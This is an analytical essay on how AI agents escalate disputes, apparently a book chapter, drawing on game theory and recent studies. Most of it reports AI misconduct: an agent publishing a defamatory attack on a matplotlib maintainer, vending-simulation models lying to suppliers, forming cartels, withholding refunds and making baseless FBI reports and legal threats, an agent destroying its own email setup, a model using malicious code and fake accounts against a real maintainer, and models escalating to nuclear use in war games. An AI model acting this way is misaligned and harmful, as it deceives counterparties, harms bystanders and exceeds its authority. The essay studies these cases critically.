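Erin isn't necessarily escalating her commitment when she bids $1.05. If a friend took over her place in the auction, along with the 95-cent bid, and thought there was a fair chance that Felix would stop, the friend would bid $1.05 too. Dan would have stopped writing letters if he had looked only at his prospects. But Erin could ignore sunk costs entirely and still lose $3, because her mistake was to enter the auction without considering what Felix would do.

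An agent therefore can't detect this trap by asking what a second agent would do with the same file. Before taking its first step, the first agent has to consider how the other side is likely to respond and what it would itself want to do next. Once it is in the contest, a deal is the best way out. Erin and Felix could have stopped at 5 and 10 cents and shared the dollar.

In practice, people seem to fall into both traps at once. Allan Teger ran versions of the dollar auction in the laboratory for *Too Much Invested to Quit* (1980), and bidding commonly went past the value of the prize. Bidders wanted to make money at first, but later they wanted to beat the other bidder or avoid looking foolish.

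Psychologists call this entrapment. In 1975 Jeffrey Rubin and Joel Brockner offered people a cash prize for solving a crossword, but the prize shrank as time passed. Participants could wait for a dictionary that other people were supposedly using, but it never came. They waited longer when the prize shrank slowly, when they had no chart of the mounting cost and when they thought they were first in line for the dictionary. Nobody was competing with them for the prize, so the experiment is better evidence about waiting than about fighting.

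Brockner, Myril Shaw and Rubin tested two possible remedies in 1979. Participants invested less when they had to decide actively to continue than when the investment continued until they stopped it. Some also set a limit beforehand, either privately or by telling the experimenter, and they generally withdrew sooner than those without one. One laboratory experiment isn't enough to establish how much making the limit public helps.

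An agent should agree its limit with its principal and keep it from the counterparty. A customer who knows that the agent will stop after eight weeks can hold it to that, but a company that knows can win by waiting. The result on automatic investment also suggests that a harness should require a fresh decision each week, because people invested more when their investment continued by default.

### A threat that becomes credible in instalments

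Paying in stages can also help a claimant, as Lucian Bebchuk showed in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (1996). Suppose the customer has an even chance of winning the $600 in court, and the case would cost each side $420. The customer would win $300 on average, for a net loss of $120. If the whole $420 were due at once, the threat to sue would be a bluff, and a company that knew the figures would ignore it.

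Now suppose each side's costs come in two stages of $210, and the two sides can settle before each stage. After the first stage, the customer has only $210 left to pay for a claim worth $300, so going on is worth $90. The company expects to lose $300 and pay another $210, a total of $510. If they divide the gap between $90 and $510 evenly, they settle for $300.

Both sides can foresee this at the start. The customer would again gain $90 by paying $210 to reach a $300 settlement, so the threat to begin is also credible. The company would again pay $510 in total, $210 in costs and $300 to settle, so the two sides settle for $300 before either has spent anything.

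The result depends on how the costs fall:

| How each side's $420 falls due | Is the threat credible? | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | No | None |
| $210, then $210 | Yes | $300 |
| $140 in each of three stages | Yes | $300 |
| $100, then $320 | No, because the last stage costs more than the claim is worth | None |
| $320, then $100 | No, because the first stage costs more than the settlement it leads to | None |

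The argument also depends on how evenly the two sides bargain. If the company could settle for the minimum of $90 after the first stage, no customer would pay $210 to complete that stage. The customer has to win at least 29% of the gap between $90 and $510 for the threat to work.

Bebchuk's argument applies to good and bad claims alike. The effect he describes helps a customer with a fair case who couldn't otherwise justify the legal costs of recovering a small loss. It also helps someone with a one-in-ten chance of winning $3,000 they aren't owed.

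### Binding oneself never to yield

A symmetric war of attrition also has solutions in which nobody spends anything. The company should quit at once if it is certain that the agent never will. Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A party can strengthen its position by making itself unable to retreat, because its opponent then has the last chance to avoid a damaging fight.

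The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Herman Kahn suggested that a driver could win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. This works only if the other driver sees it happen in time to swerve. Schelling described a weaker form of pressure, now known as brinkmanship. Few people would believe a threat to cause a disaster deliberately, but a party can credibly raise the risk of an accidental one and see who backs down first.

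Software can probably commit itself to a position more easily than a person can. A customer could make the agent unable to accept less than $600 and tell the company so. But the company can't see the agent's settings, and any customer can claim to have an inflexible agent. The company also knows the customer can change the settings later. The commitment works only if the company can verify it and the customer can't easily undo it.

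The main objection to making an agent unable to yield is that both sides can do it. Suppose two agents that can yield would split the disputed $600 evenly. If only one can yield, it sees that the other can't and gives up immediately. If neither can yield, each spends $60 a week for 25 weeks, until the payment service ends the dispute and divides the money.

| | Other agent can compromise | Other agent can never yield |
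|---|---|---|
| **Agent can compromise** | $300 | $0 |
| **Agent can never yield** | $600 | −$1,200 |

An inflexible agent, one that cannot yield, earns more on average than one that can compromise, as long as fewer than one agent in five is inflexible. At one in five, both kinds earn an average of $240, less than the $300 each agent would get if all of them could compromise. One dispute in 25 is then between two inflexible agents, and each side loses $1,200. Inflexibility is therefore an advantage only when few other people choose it, and a company that sold an inflexible agent to millions of customers would soon have its agents fighting each other.

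### Language models in simulated conflicts

Some language models play Chicken as if they couldn't swerve. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models on five games, with 300 single-round matches for each pairing. IBM's Granite4.1 8B refused to swerve in 96% of its rounds of Chicken, while the smaller and larger versions of the same model always swerved. The reckless version scored 70 out of 100 on average, and the other two scored about 87. The number of points lost through recklessness depends on how heavily a game punishes a crash. The models also couldn't signal their commitment in advance, so the study tested refusing to swerve without the signal that Schelling thought it needed.

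*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied much longer contests. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose one of thirty actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, and a leader who gained enough territory won outright.

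In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even a symbolic one. Threats rarely worked, as opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. One game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Payne suggests that each copy believed the other's threats and escalated faster in response. This is roughly what the objection to Schelling predicts, but one game is very little evidence.

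GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. With a deadline, the median of its highest escalation level in each game also rose, from deploying tactical nuclear weapons to threatening cities. An agent that seems patient in a dispute with no end date might therefore behave quite differently in the last week before a filing deadline.

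*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) found a similar effect in a much simpler game. In each period, two models chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for each model were attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while peaceful. Four models each played twenty games under each set of conditions.

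| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players who knew there were ten periods | 100% |
| Two players who could exchange messages, unknown length | 42.5% |

Rational players could produce the result for a known ending. Attacking is the better choice in the last period because there is no future left to protect. That leaves no reason to hold back in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The result for messages is more useful. Although the messages weren't binding, they prevented about a third of the attacks. When a dispute seems about to turn into a fight, an agent should probably keep talking even if neither side can make a binding promise.

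The choice of model can matter as much as the rules. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed from one generation to the next, falling among OpenAI's small models and rising among Google's.

Models with similar overall cooperation rates could differ sharply in the last of ten rounds, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro never did, though it had cooperated more than half the time until then. A dispute over a cancelled party is usually like a last round, because the customer and the company may never deal with each other again. An agent's good behaviour in a long business relationship may not predict how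 it will act in such a dispute.

### How much the game decides

The design of the simulation does much to explain Payne's most alarming result, that models never made concessions. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, three allies had said they would reconsider their security commitments if the player backed down.

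The labels also matter. On 45 occasions, about 7% of all choices, a model returned all its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Payne counts this as restoring the status quo, but a leader who had spent ten turns capturing territory might well call it a concession.

The effect of deadlines is also hard to separate from the effect of the scenarios, since Payne acknowledges that the games with and without deadlines used different ones. In one deadline scenario, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another, a government facing overthrow was told that "all options must be considered". But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in both of its games about a race for mineral deposits, which had a fifteen-turn deadline and no threat to national survival, so the deadline itself probably had some effect. Whoever was ahead when time ran out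 won everything, so a player who was behind had nothing to lose by gambling at the end.

Simulated accidents made the outcomes look worse. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation sometimes randomly replaced it with a more extreme one. The LessWrong critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* notes that this happened 46 times and always increased escalation. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and Gemini chose the third deliberately. The critique also notes that no model used tactical nuclear weapons or anything worse in more than 11% of its actions. The 95% figure is so high partly because it counts every game in which either side used a tactical nuclear weapon even once.

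Models look more restrained when they answer a single question with no territory to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 76 crisis scenarios in many versions. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices significantly for three models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. The rate varied more with the country the model advised, averaging 31% for North Korea and about 10% for the United States.

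These answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In nearly a quarter, it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. If agents are similarly inconsistent in disputes, one successful trial of a refund agent is weak evidence that it won't make a threat the next time it reads the same file.

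Framing also has a strong effect on newer models. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, play more than 3,600 games simulating the American attempt to acquire Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented the situation as possible coercion by the United States. Prompts that emphasised international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future brought escalation almost back to its original level, at least in English.

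More detailed scenarios may also produce less dramatic endings. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay by the researcher Leo Keay, describes simulations of conflicts such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Keay had a model read military doctrine and historical cases, then weigh escalation against restraint. Most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. The essay gives no figures. Its results are also no more neutral than Payne's, because an instruction to consider restraint is a framing too.

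Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that war games played by language models provide evidence about the models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They also suggest that models may escalate because the classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept a defeat. If that is right, an agent in a consumer dispute might behave better than one in a war game, because its training data contains plenty of ordinary compromises over refunds. But the data also contains plenty of angry complaint letters, and the war games don't show which would have more influence.

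The rules and the story account for much of the escalation, but not all of it. Claude and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the same open-ended crises, and the three Granite models played the same game of Chicken. A developer therefore has to test the particular model in the kind of dispute it will handle, with the instructions customers actually write. For example, "Get my $600 back by Friday, and don't let them bully me" contains a deadline, an all-or-nothing target and a story about coercion. The developer could give the agent the same file with and without each of these, run every version many times, and count how often the agent makes a threat or turns down a reasonable offer.

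## Escalating the means: from a complaint to coercion

An agent that decides to continue a dispute still has to choose how. After two refusals, it could send another email about the $600 deposit, file in small-claims court or forge a phone record. If forgery is easy and usually works, the stopping rule will favour it unless the rule also counts the harm to other people.

### From mild to severe

| Means | Example from the deposit dispute | Why the company might pay |
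|---|---|---|
| Repeating the request | A second email asking for the $600 | It reconsiders |
| New evidence | The record of the phone call | It learns that the claim is good |
| Appeal to a higher authority | A complaint to the hall's owner or the card issuer | Someone with power over the decision overrules it |
| Public criticism | An online review | It wants to keep other customers |
| Legal action | A small-claims case | A court orders it to |
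| Threats | "Pay by Friday or we'll post reviews everywhere" | It fears what will happen if it refuses |
| Deception | A forged phone record | It believes something false |
| Sabotage | Fake bookings that keep the hall empty | It wants the damage to stop |

The order is only a rough guide. A lawsuit can burden a company far more than a vague threat, and one bad review may do less harm than months of letters.

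Another test is whether a step works better when the claim is good. Phone records help only a customer who did phone, and a court can read the contract and reject the claim. But a threat to post reviews everywhere would work just as well for a customer who had never phoned. A step is coercive if it works by making refusal painful, whatever the merits of the claim. Deception and sabotage don't depend on the merits either, so they can work even against a company that is in the right.

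### When a stronger step is proportionate

A step is proportionate if its likely gain justifies the harm it does to others and no milder step would work about as well. The likely gain depends on the stake and on how much the step raises the chance of success. Irreversible harm should count for more, because the agent may later find it was wrong.

Suppose a step would add $90 to what the customer can expect to recover, after the customer's own costs, if the company is in the wrong. If the company is in the right, the customer has no claim to the money and the step only harms the company, by an amount *H*. If *q* is the probability that the company is in the wrong, the step is worth taking when *q* × $90 is greater than (1 − *q*) × *H*.

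| Step | Harm if the company is innocent | How sure the agent must be that it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| An email | $20 | 18% |
| A complaint to a regulator | $200 | 69% |
| A public accusation of fraud | $2,000 | 96% |

An agent can therefore ask a question on mere suspicion, but it has to be nearly certain before it makes an accusation. The formula makes accusations easier to justify, because it ignores any harm to a company that is in the wrong. It also leaves out milder alternatives. If sending the phone records would probably get the money without an accusation, the agent should do that first.

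Weighing gains against harms becomes a weak safeguard when the stake is large. If the deposit were $60,000 and the step added $9,000, the same formula would let the agent accuse the company of fraud when it was only 18% sure. A large enough claim could also justify forgery. An agent therefore also needs some fixed limits, such as never using deception, sabotage or threats of unlawful harm. These limits will occasionally cost a customer money that a lie would have recovered from a dishonest company. That seems acceptable, because the agent makes the estimates itself and has often heard only the customer's side.

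### Reviews, lawsuits and a hundred polite emails

Suppose the customer wants to post a review stating that the company kept a $600 deposit after a cancellation. The review could be accurate and still mislead readers by leaving out that the written notice came two days late. A review that includes the company's reason is usually proportionate, because readers can judge for themselves and any bookings the company loses result from its own policy. Naming the employee who signed the refusal is harder to justify, since she probably didn't write the contract and an online attack could follow her to her next job.

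Offering to withhold a bad review in return for $600 turns the review into a threat. If the review is true and useful, other customers lose the warning, and if it is unfair, the company pays to avoid a harm it doesn't deserve. The agent should argue for the refund on its merits and let the customer decide separately whether to post the review.

A threat to sue can be fair if the customer means to carry it out. It gives the company a chance to avoid the cost of a hearing, and if the company ignores it, a neutral court decides. By the earlier estimates, going to court is worth $240 to the customer after costs, so the customer has good reason to sue. If court weren't worth its cost and the customer didn't intend to file, the threat would be a bluff, which is a form of deception. The agent also needs the customer's agreement before it makes the threat, because otherwise it would be announcing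 a lawsuit that nobody has decided to bring.

If an agent sends a company a hundred polite emails, each one would count as the mildest kind of step. But if each takes $20 of staff time, together they cost the company $2,000, which is more than three times the deposit and as much as the false accusation in the table. The emails after the first few contain no new argument, so a company that gives in after the hundredth is paying to make them stop. This is coercion even though no single email contains a threat, so an agent should judge the whole campaign as well as the next message.

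### The matplotlib case

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, volunteers on matplotlib, a chart-drawing library for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. His *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* recounts how the agent, called MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to the library. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. According to Willison (2026), the change was a minor performance improvement that responded to an issue labelled "Good first issue".

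Shambaugh closed the request, which was routine. Matplotlib's policy requires a human to show that they understand any new code, because coding agents have brought its volunteers a surge of poor contributions.

The agent then published a blog post about him and linked to it in the discussion. It had gone through his past contributions to build a case that he was a hypocrite and had searched the web for personal information. In the post, it accused him of prejudice and of protecting "his little fiefdom", and claimed that he felt threatened by AI. Some of the details were made up. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including "Fight back".

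The agent later apologised in the discussion and in another post, but it left the attack up and kept proposing changes to other projects. The original request, the attack and the apology all came within 59 hours.

Shambaugh refused the code because he had left the work for a new programmer to learn from, not out of envy. He explains in a follow-up that he had found the improvement himself and spent longer describing it than he would have needed to write the code. After further discussion, the maintainers also decided that the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

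The attack was therefore disproportionate. It put a volunteer's reputation at risk for, at most, a small speed-up that the maintainers turned out not to want. The agent could also have taken an obvious, milder step and asked its operator to join the discussion, since the policy called for a human.

The apology could not undo the harm either. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that AI had invented and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, but by then Shambaugh had needed to correct false statements from two sources.

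### What the operator had asked for

The person running the agent came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a social experiment. They said they had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, propose the changes and blog often about the work. When it reported a comment on one of its proposals, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

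The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the negative reactions, the operator told it only that it "should act more professional". The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

The agent also had a personality file that described it as a "scientific programming God". The file contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and not to be "an asshole". It did not mention retaliation. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI.

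If the operator's account is true, the instructions weakened two ordinary checks on escalation. The operator had told the agent not to ask first, so it had little reason to do so before it published. The instruction not to stand down also did not help it recognise when it was wrong. A language model can nearly always produce an argument that it is right, so a refund agent with that instruction might treat every refusal as a reason to press harder.

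### Wrongs that never happened

Some agents have escalated disputes that had no basis. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that its business had failed and declared it closed. The simulation had no option to close the business and kept charging the usual $2 daily fee. The model treated the fee as theft and reported it to the FBI. In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly accused a supplier of failing to deliver and sent it increasingly extreme legal threats, with deadlines that shrank to one second.

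If the fee had been a real theft, telling the police would have been reasonable. But the model was wrong about the facts, and a rule against severe means would have limited its response without correcting that mistake. The model needed to check whether the fee was part of the rules and whether closing the business was possible. Backlund and Petersson found that models rarely recovered from such breakdowns, and saw no clear link between the breakdowns and when a model's memory filled up.

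These results come from 2024 models and are now dated. A newer model has made almost the opposite mistake. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a later version of the benchmark, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that customers' complaints were test questions. The model had some grounds for suspicion, since the benchmark's description mentions dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. But an agent that treats every complaint as a trick can wrong an honest customer without making a threat.

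### Lying to suppliers and refusing refunds

In 2026 the misconduct in these simulations was more calculated. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a vending machine for a simulated year and scores it by its final account balance, so giving a refund lowers the score and lying to win a discount raises it. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location.

Like the company in the deposit dispute, these agents decide whether to pay customers who ask for money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 made up supplier bids, broke eleven truces and, across six runs, paid $8.54 in refunds. That averages $1.42 per simulated year, in a business that finished the year with about $11,000 on average.

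A complaint is a mild step, but an agent can still make one in bad faith. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes an Arena game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 sent Sol an angry email but declined to report it, because it saw Sol's move as competition, not fraud. When Opus 5 cut its own price to $2.14, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a fine or disqualification. The complaint was worse than breaking the agreement. Customers were better off once the agreement to keep prices up collapsed, while the complaint was meant to punish a rival for doing what Sol had just done itself.

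The management answered every report by saying that it might or might not act, and it never acted. This removed one of the milder ways of resolving a dispute and left the agents to either fight or drop it.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, but it still refused to refund customers and lied to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the false figure.

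Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number. By this definition, GPT-6 Sol also lied, and it was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen do so. Lying got Opus 5.5 a cheaper soda, but GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned the most, averaging $15,515 compared with $9,235 for Opus 5.5.

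Claude Fable 5's reasoning suggests that knowing a rule isn't enough to make a model follow it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes it describing price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the run, it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depended on how easily others would detect the behaviour. If so, those limits are a poor guide to proportionality, which depends on how much harm a step does.

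### Drastic steps with nobody to fight

An agent can also overreact when it has no opponent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers interacted with agents that had their own email accounts, files and memory. One researcher emailed a secret to an agent that belonged to someone else, then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its own email setup. It lost access to its mail, but the message stayed on the provider's server, so wiping the setup had not protected the secret.

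This was partly a mistake about feasibility, but it also shows how a missing tool can lead to a more drastic step. Nobody had refused the agent anything. It couldn't take a precise action, so it took a crude one. A refund agent without access to small-claims court might similarly resort to a public accusation.

The same study describes a loop in which two agents began relaying messages to each other at a researcher's request and continued for more than a week. Each message was harmless, like each of the hundred polite emails, but the exchange was wasteful because it had no stopping point.

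### Pressure on a real maintainer

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The test gave the model internet access and ran with its cyber safeguards switched off. The institute says no harm resulted.

The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it about the situation separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. This resembles a model recognising that a task is blocked but continuing anyway, except that here an outsider bore the risk. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also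 said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to situations they believe are real.

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That judgement seems right even though the test had switched off some safeguards, because permission to attempt a difficult security task doesn't include permission to deceive a bystander.

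In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI found that the agents' persistence on apparently impossible tasks also contributed to the incident.

### Real disputes and imagined ones

| Case | Was there a real dispute? | Most severe step |
|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | Yes, but the agent invented the motive for the refusal | Public attack on a person |
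| The $2 fee | No, the fee was part of the rules | Report to the FBI |
| The missing delivery | No, the supplier had done nothing wrong | Legal threats |
| Vending-Bench in 2026 | Yes, over prices and refunds, though simulated | Deception |
| The secret email | No, nobody opposed the agent | Destroying its own email setup |
| The UK test | Yes, the maintainer could refuse the code | Malicious code and fake accounts |

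Checking the facts would have prevented the false accusation against the supplier. It might also have restrained the matplotlib agent, because Shambaugh had given his reason. It would not have prevented Opus 5.5's lies, because Andon Labs counted only cases where the model had the truth in front of it or knew it was inventing a figure. An agent therefore needs to verify a grievance before escalating, and needs limits on the means it uses even when the grievance is real.

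In most of these cases, a severe step was no harder for the agent to take than a mild one. A person who considers attacking a volunteer by name has to spend an evening writing the post, and may feel ashamed or worry about being sued. The matplotlib agent could research and publish its attack with the same tools it used for ordinary work. Its operator had told it to respond without asking, and there was no other check before publication. In the vending simulations, the scoring gave the agents a reason to deceive and did not penalize deception.

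A harness can make severe steps harder to take without relying on the model's judgement. It could let a refund agent send emails freely but hold anything addressed to the public, a court or the police until someone has reviewed it. This rule would have held the attack on Shambaugh as a draft. It would not catch a lie in an ordinary email to a supplier, because a reviewer who doesn't know the real price can't tell that email from an honest one.

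### How far an incident shows a tendency

The matplotlib case shows that an agent with unremarkable instructions can probably produce an attack like this, but not how often agents do so. Shambaugh writes that people had installed the software behind such agents on hundreds of thousands of computers. Nobody counted the refusals that those agents accepted quietly, and this case became famous because it was unusual. We also can't learn much from it about any particular model, because the operator switched between several, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports. And by Shambaugh's odds, there is a one-in-four chance that a human directed, approved or wrote the attack.

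Experiments can supply the missing count, but many are designed to find bad behaviour. Anthropic (2026) calls the matplotlib case a real-world warning sign and describes simulations that tested at least fourteen models from six developers. Its researchers were looking for serious misalignment, so their results are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they do it in ordinary work.

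Repeated runs of one simulation can reveal a tendency within that simulation. Opus 5 formed cartels in all six of its Arena games, which would happen less than 5% of the time if its chance of forming one in each game were only 60%. Opus 5.5 formed none in four games. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a split this complete would occur only once in 210 times. The games had different competitors, which could explain part of the difference.

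The evidence is weaker for Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, Fable 5 would still lead by at least that much about one time in twenty by chance.

These differences also show how quickly a tendency can change between releases. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that several earlier Claude models formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. Fable 5 then showed some of the earlier behaviors again.

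Even a well-measured tendency in a simulation may not hold in a real dispute. As with the war games, the rules and scoring shape the result. A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Fable 5 used the simulation as an excuse to skip a payment, while Fable 5.2 became suspicious and placed only small orders. Suspicion can therefore make an agent look worse or better than it would with real customers. Real businesses would provide better evidence, but those studied closely have been small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with more than 500 users and total sales of just over $14,000.

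Researchers can learn far more from an incident if they can replay it. The UK institute knew which model it had tested and under what conditions, so it could change one detail at a time and count the attacks. Nobody can do the same for the matplotlib incident without the activity logs and the name of the model that wrote the post. Developers of refund agents could allow such replays by keeping a complete record of every dispute, including those where the agent accepted a refusal.

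## Check-ins and the authority to settle

Suppose the company raises its offer from $250 to $400. The agent estimated earlier that going to court is worth $240 to the customer after costs, so the new offer looks good. The agent has to decide whether to accept it or ask the customer first.

A check-in is a pause in which the agent reports to its principal and asks for a decision. Settlement authority is the power the principal gives the agent to accept or reject a binding deal. Whether to check in depends mainly on how unsure the agent is, but the agent must also stay within its authority. If the principal has said "don't agree to anything without me", the agent must ask even if it is 99% sure of the answer. If the principal has said "take anything over $350", the agent may accept a $400 offer, but it can still ask if something about the offer seems odd.

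### When a question is worth asking

An agent with settlement authority should ask the customer when the expected loss from guessing wrong exceeds the cost of interrupting them. Suppose the $400 offer requires the customer to give up every claim against the company, and the agent doesn't know whether the company also owes the customer $310 for catering. If it doesn't, accepting leaves the customer $160 better off than going to court. If it does, the customer gives up claims worth $550 in total, so accepting leaves them $150 worse off. Asking takes $10 worth of the customer's time.

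If the agent is 80% sure that there is no catering claim, accepting without asking has an expected loss of 20% of $150, or $30, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, the expected loss is $7.50, which is less than the cost of asking, so it should accept without asking. The expected loss equals the cost of asking when the agent is just over 93% sure.

The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. If an agent claims to be 95% sure but is right 80% of the time, it calculates an average loss of $7.50 per guess but actually loses $30. Lin and colleagues found that even the best models' cost estimates were often wrong, so a developer should measure how often the agent is right when it claims to be 95% sure, and use that figure in place of 95%.

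A question is also useless if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. The customer will always agree to send the company proof of the phone call, so asking wastes $10.

Waiting for an answer can cost more than the interruption. If the offer expires at midnight, the customer is asleep, and the agent is 80% sure that accepting is right, waiting has an 80% chance of losing the customer $160. That makes the expected loss $128, compared with $30 from accepting. An agent with authority to settle should accept, but one without it can't, however good the offer looks, and should ask the company for another day.

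### Answers that can't be taken back

Accepting a final deal needs more care than declining an offer that stays open, because only the acceptance is hard to undo. If the agent wrongly declines $400 on Monday and the offer is still open on Tuesday, it can correct the mistake with one more email. If it wrongly accepts, the customer gives up the catering claim for good.

The agent shouldn't assume an offer will stay open. In English and American contract law, a rejection or a counteroffer normally ends the original offer, unless the other side has indicated otherwise. The company may be willing to repeat its offer, but it doesn't have to. Before it counters, the agent can ask the company to confirm the $400 will remain available until Friday. Declining an offer that is about to disappear is as final as accepting it, so it needs the same care.

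The agent can also reply that it will recommend the deal to the customer, which keeps the negotiation going without committing anyone. That reply has to be true. A negotiator who has full authority but pretends to need someone else's approval, to win a better price, is deceiving the other side.

### What lawyers have to ask their clients

Lawyers have faced the same problem for much longer. The American Bar Association, the main professional body for American lawyers, publishes model rules of conduct that states adopt with their own changes. Rule 1.2, as set out in the association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), leaves the objectives of a case to the client and requires the lawyer to consult the client about the means. It also states that "a lawyer shall abide by a client's decision whether to settle a matter."

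A client can still authorise specific actions in advance, according to the association's comments, reprinted in the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.2. Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority*. The lawyer can rely on that permission until circumstances change materially, and the client can withdraw it at any time. If the customer said "take anything over $350" before the agent found proof of the phone call, the agent should therefore ask whether that figure still stands.

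The comments in the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.4. Client Communications* require a lawyer to pass on a settlement offer promptly, unless the client has already said what to do with it. A lawyer should ordinarily consult the client about tactics likely to be expensive or to "injure or coerce others", but needn't explain negotiating strategy in detail. If a decision can't wait, as sometimes happens during a trial, the lawyer may act first and report afterwards. The lawyer and client can agree on occasional reports for routine matters.

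These rules divide decisions by what is at stake, not by how hard they are. A lawyer usually knows more than the client about how to word a letter, but the client knows better how much the money matters and whether they are willing to hurt somebody to get it. According to the comments on Rule 1.2, lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and on possible harm to third parties.

New Hampshire left the sentence about settlement out of its version of the rule. Its drafters agreed that the decision belongs to the client, but feared that lawyers would read a short list of client decisions as complete. A system prompt that requires an agent to ask before settling or suing carries a similar risk, because the agent may conclude that it can post a public accusation without asking.

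A customer could grant authority over the deposit like this:

| Situation | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| The company offers at least $350 in cash with no conditions | Accepts and tells the customer |
| It offers less and confirms that the offer will stay open | Makes a counteroffer and mentions it in the weekly report |
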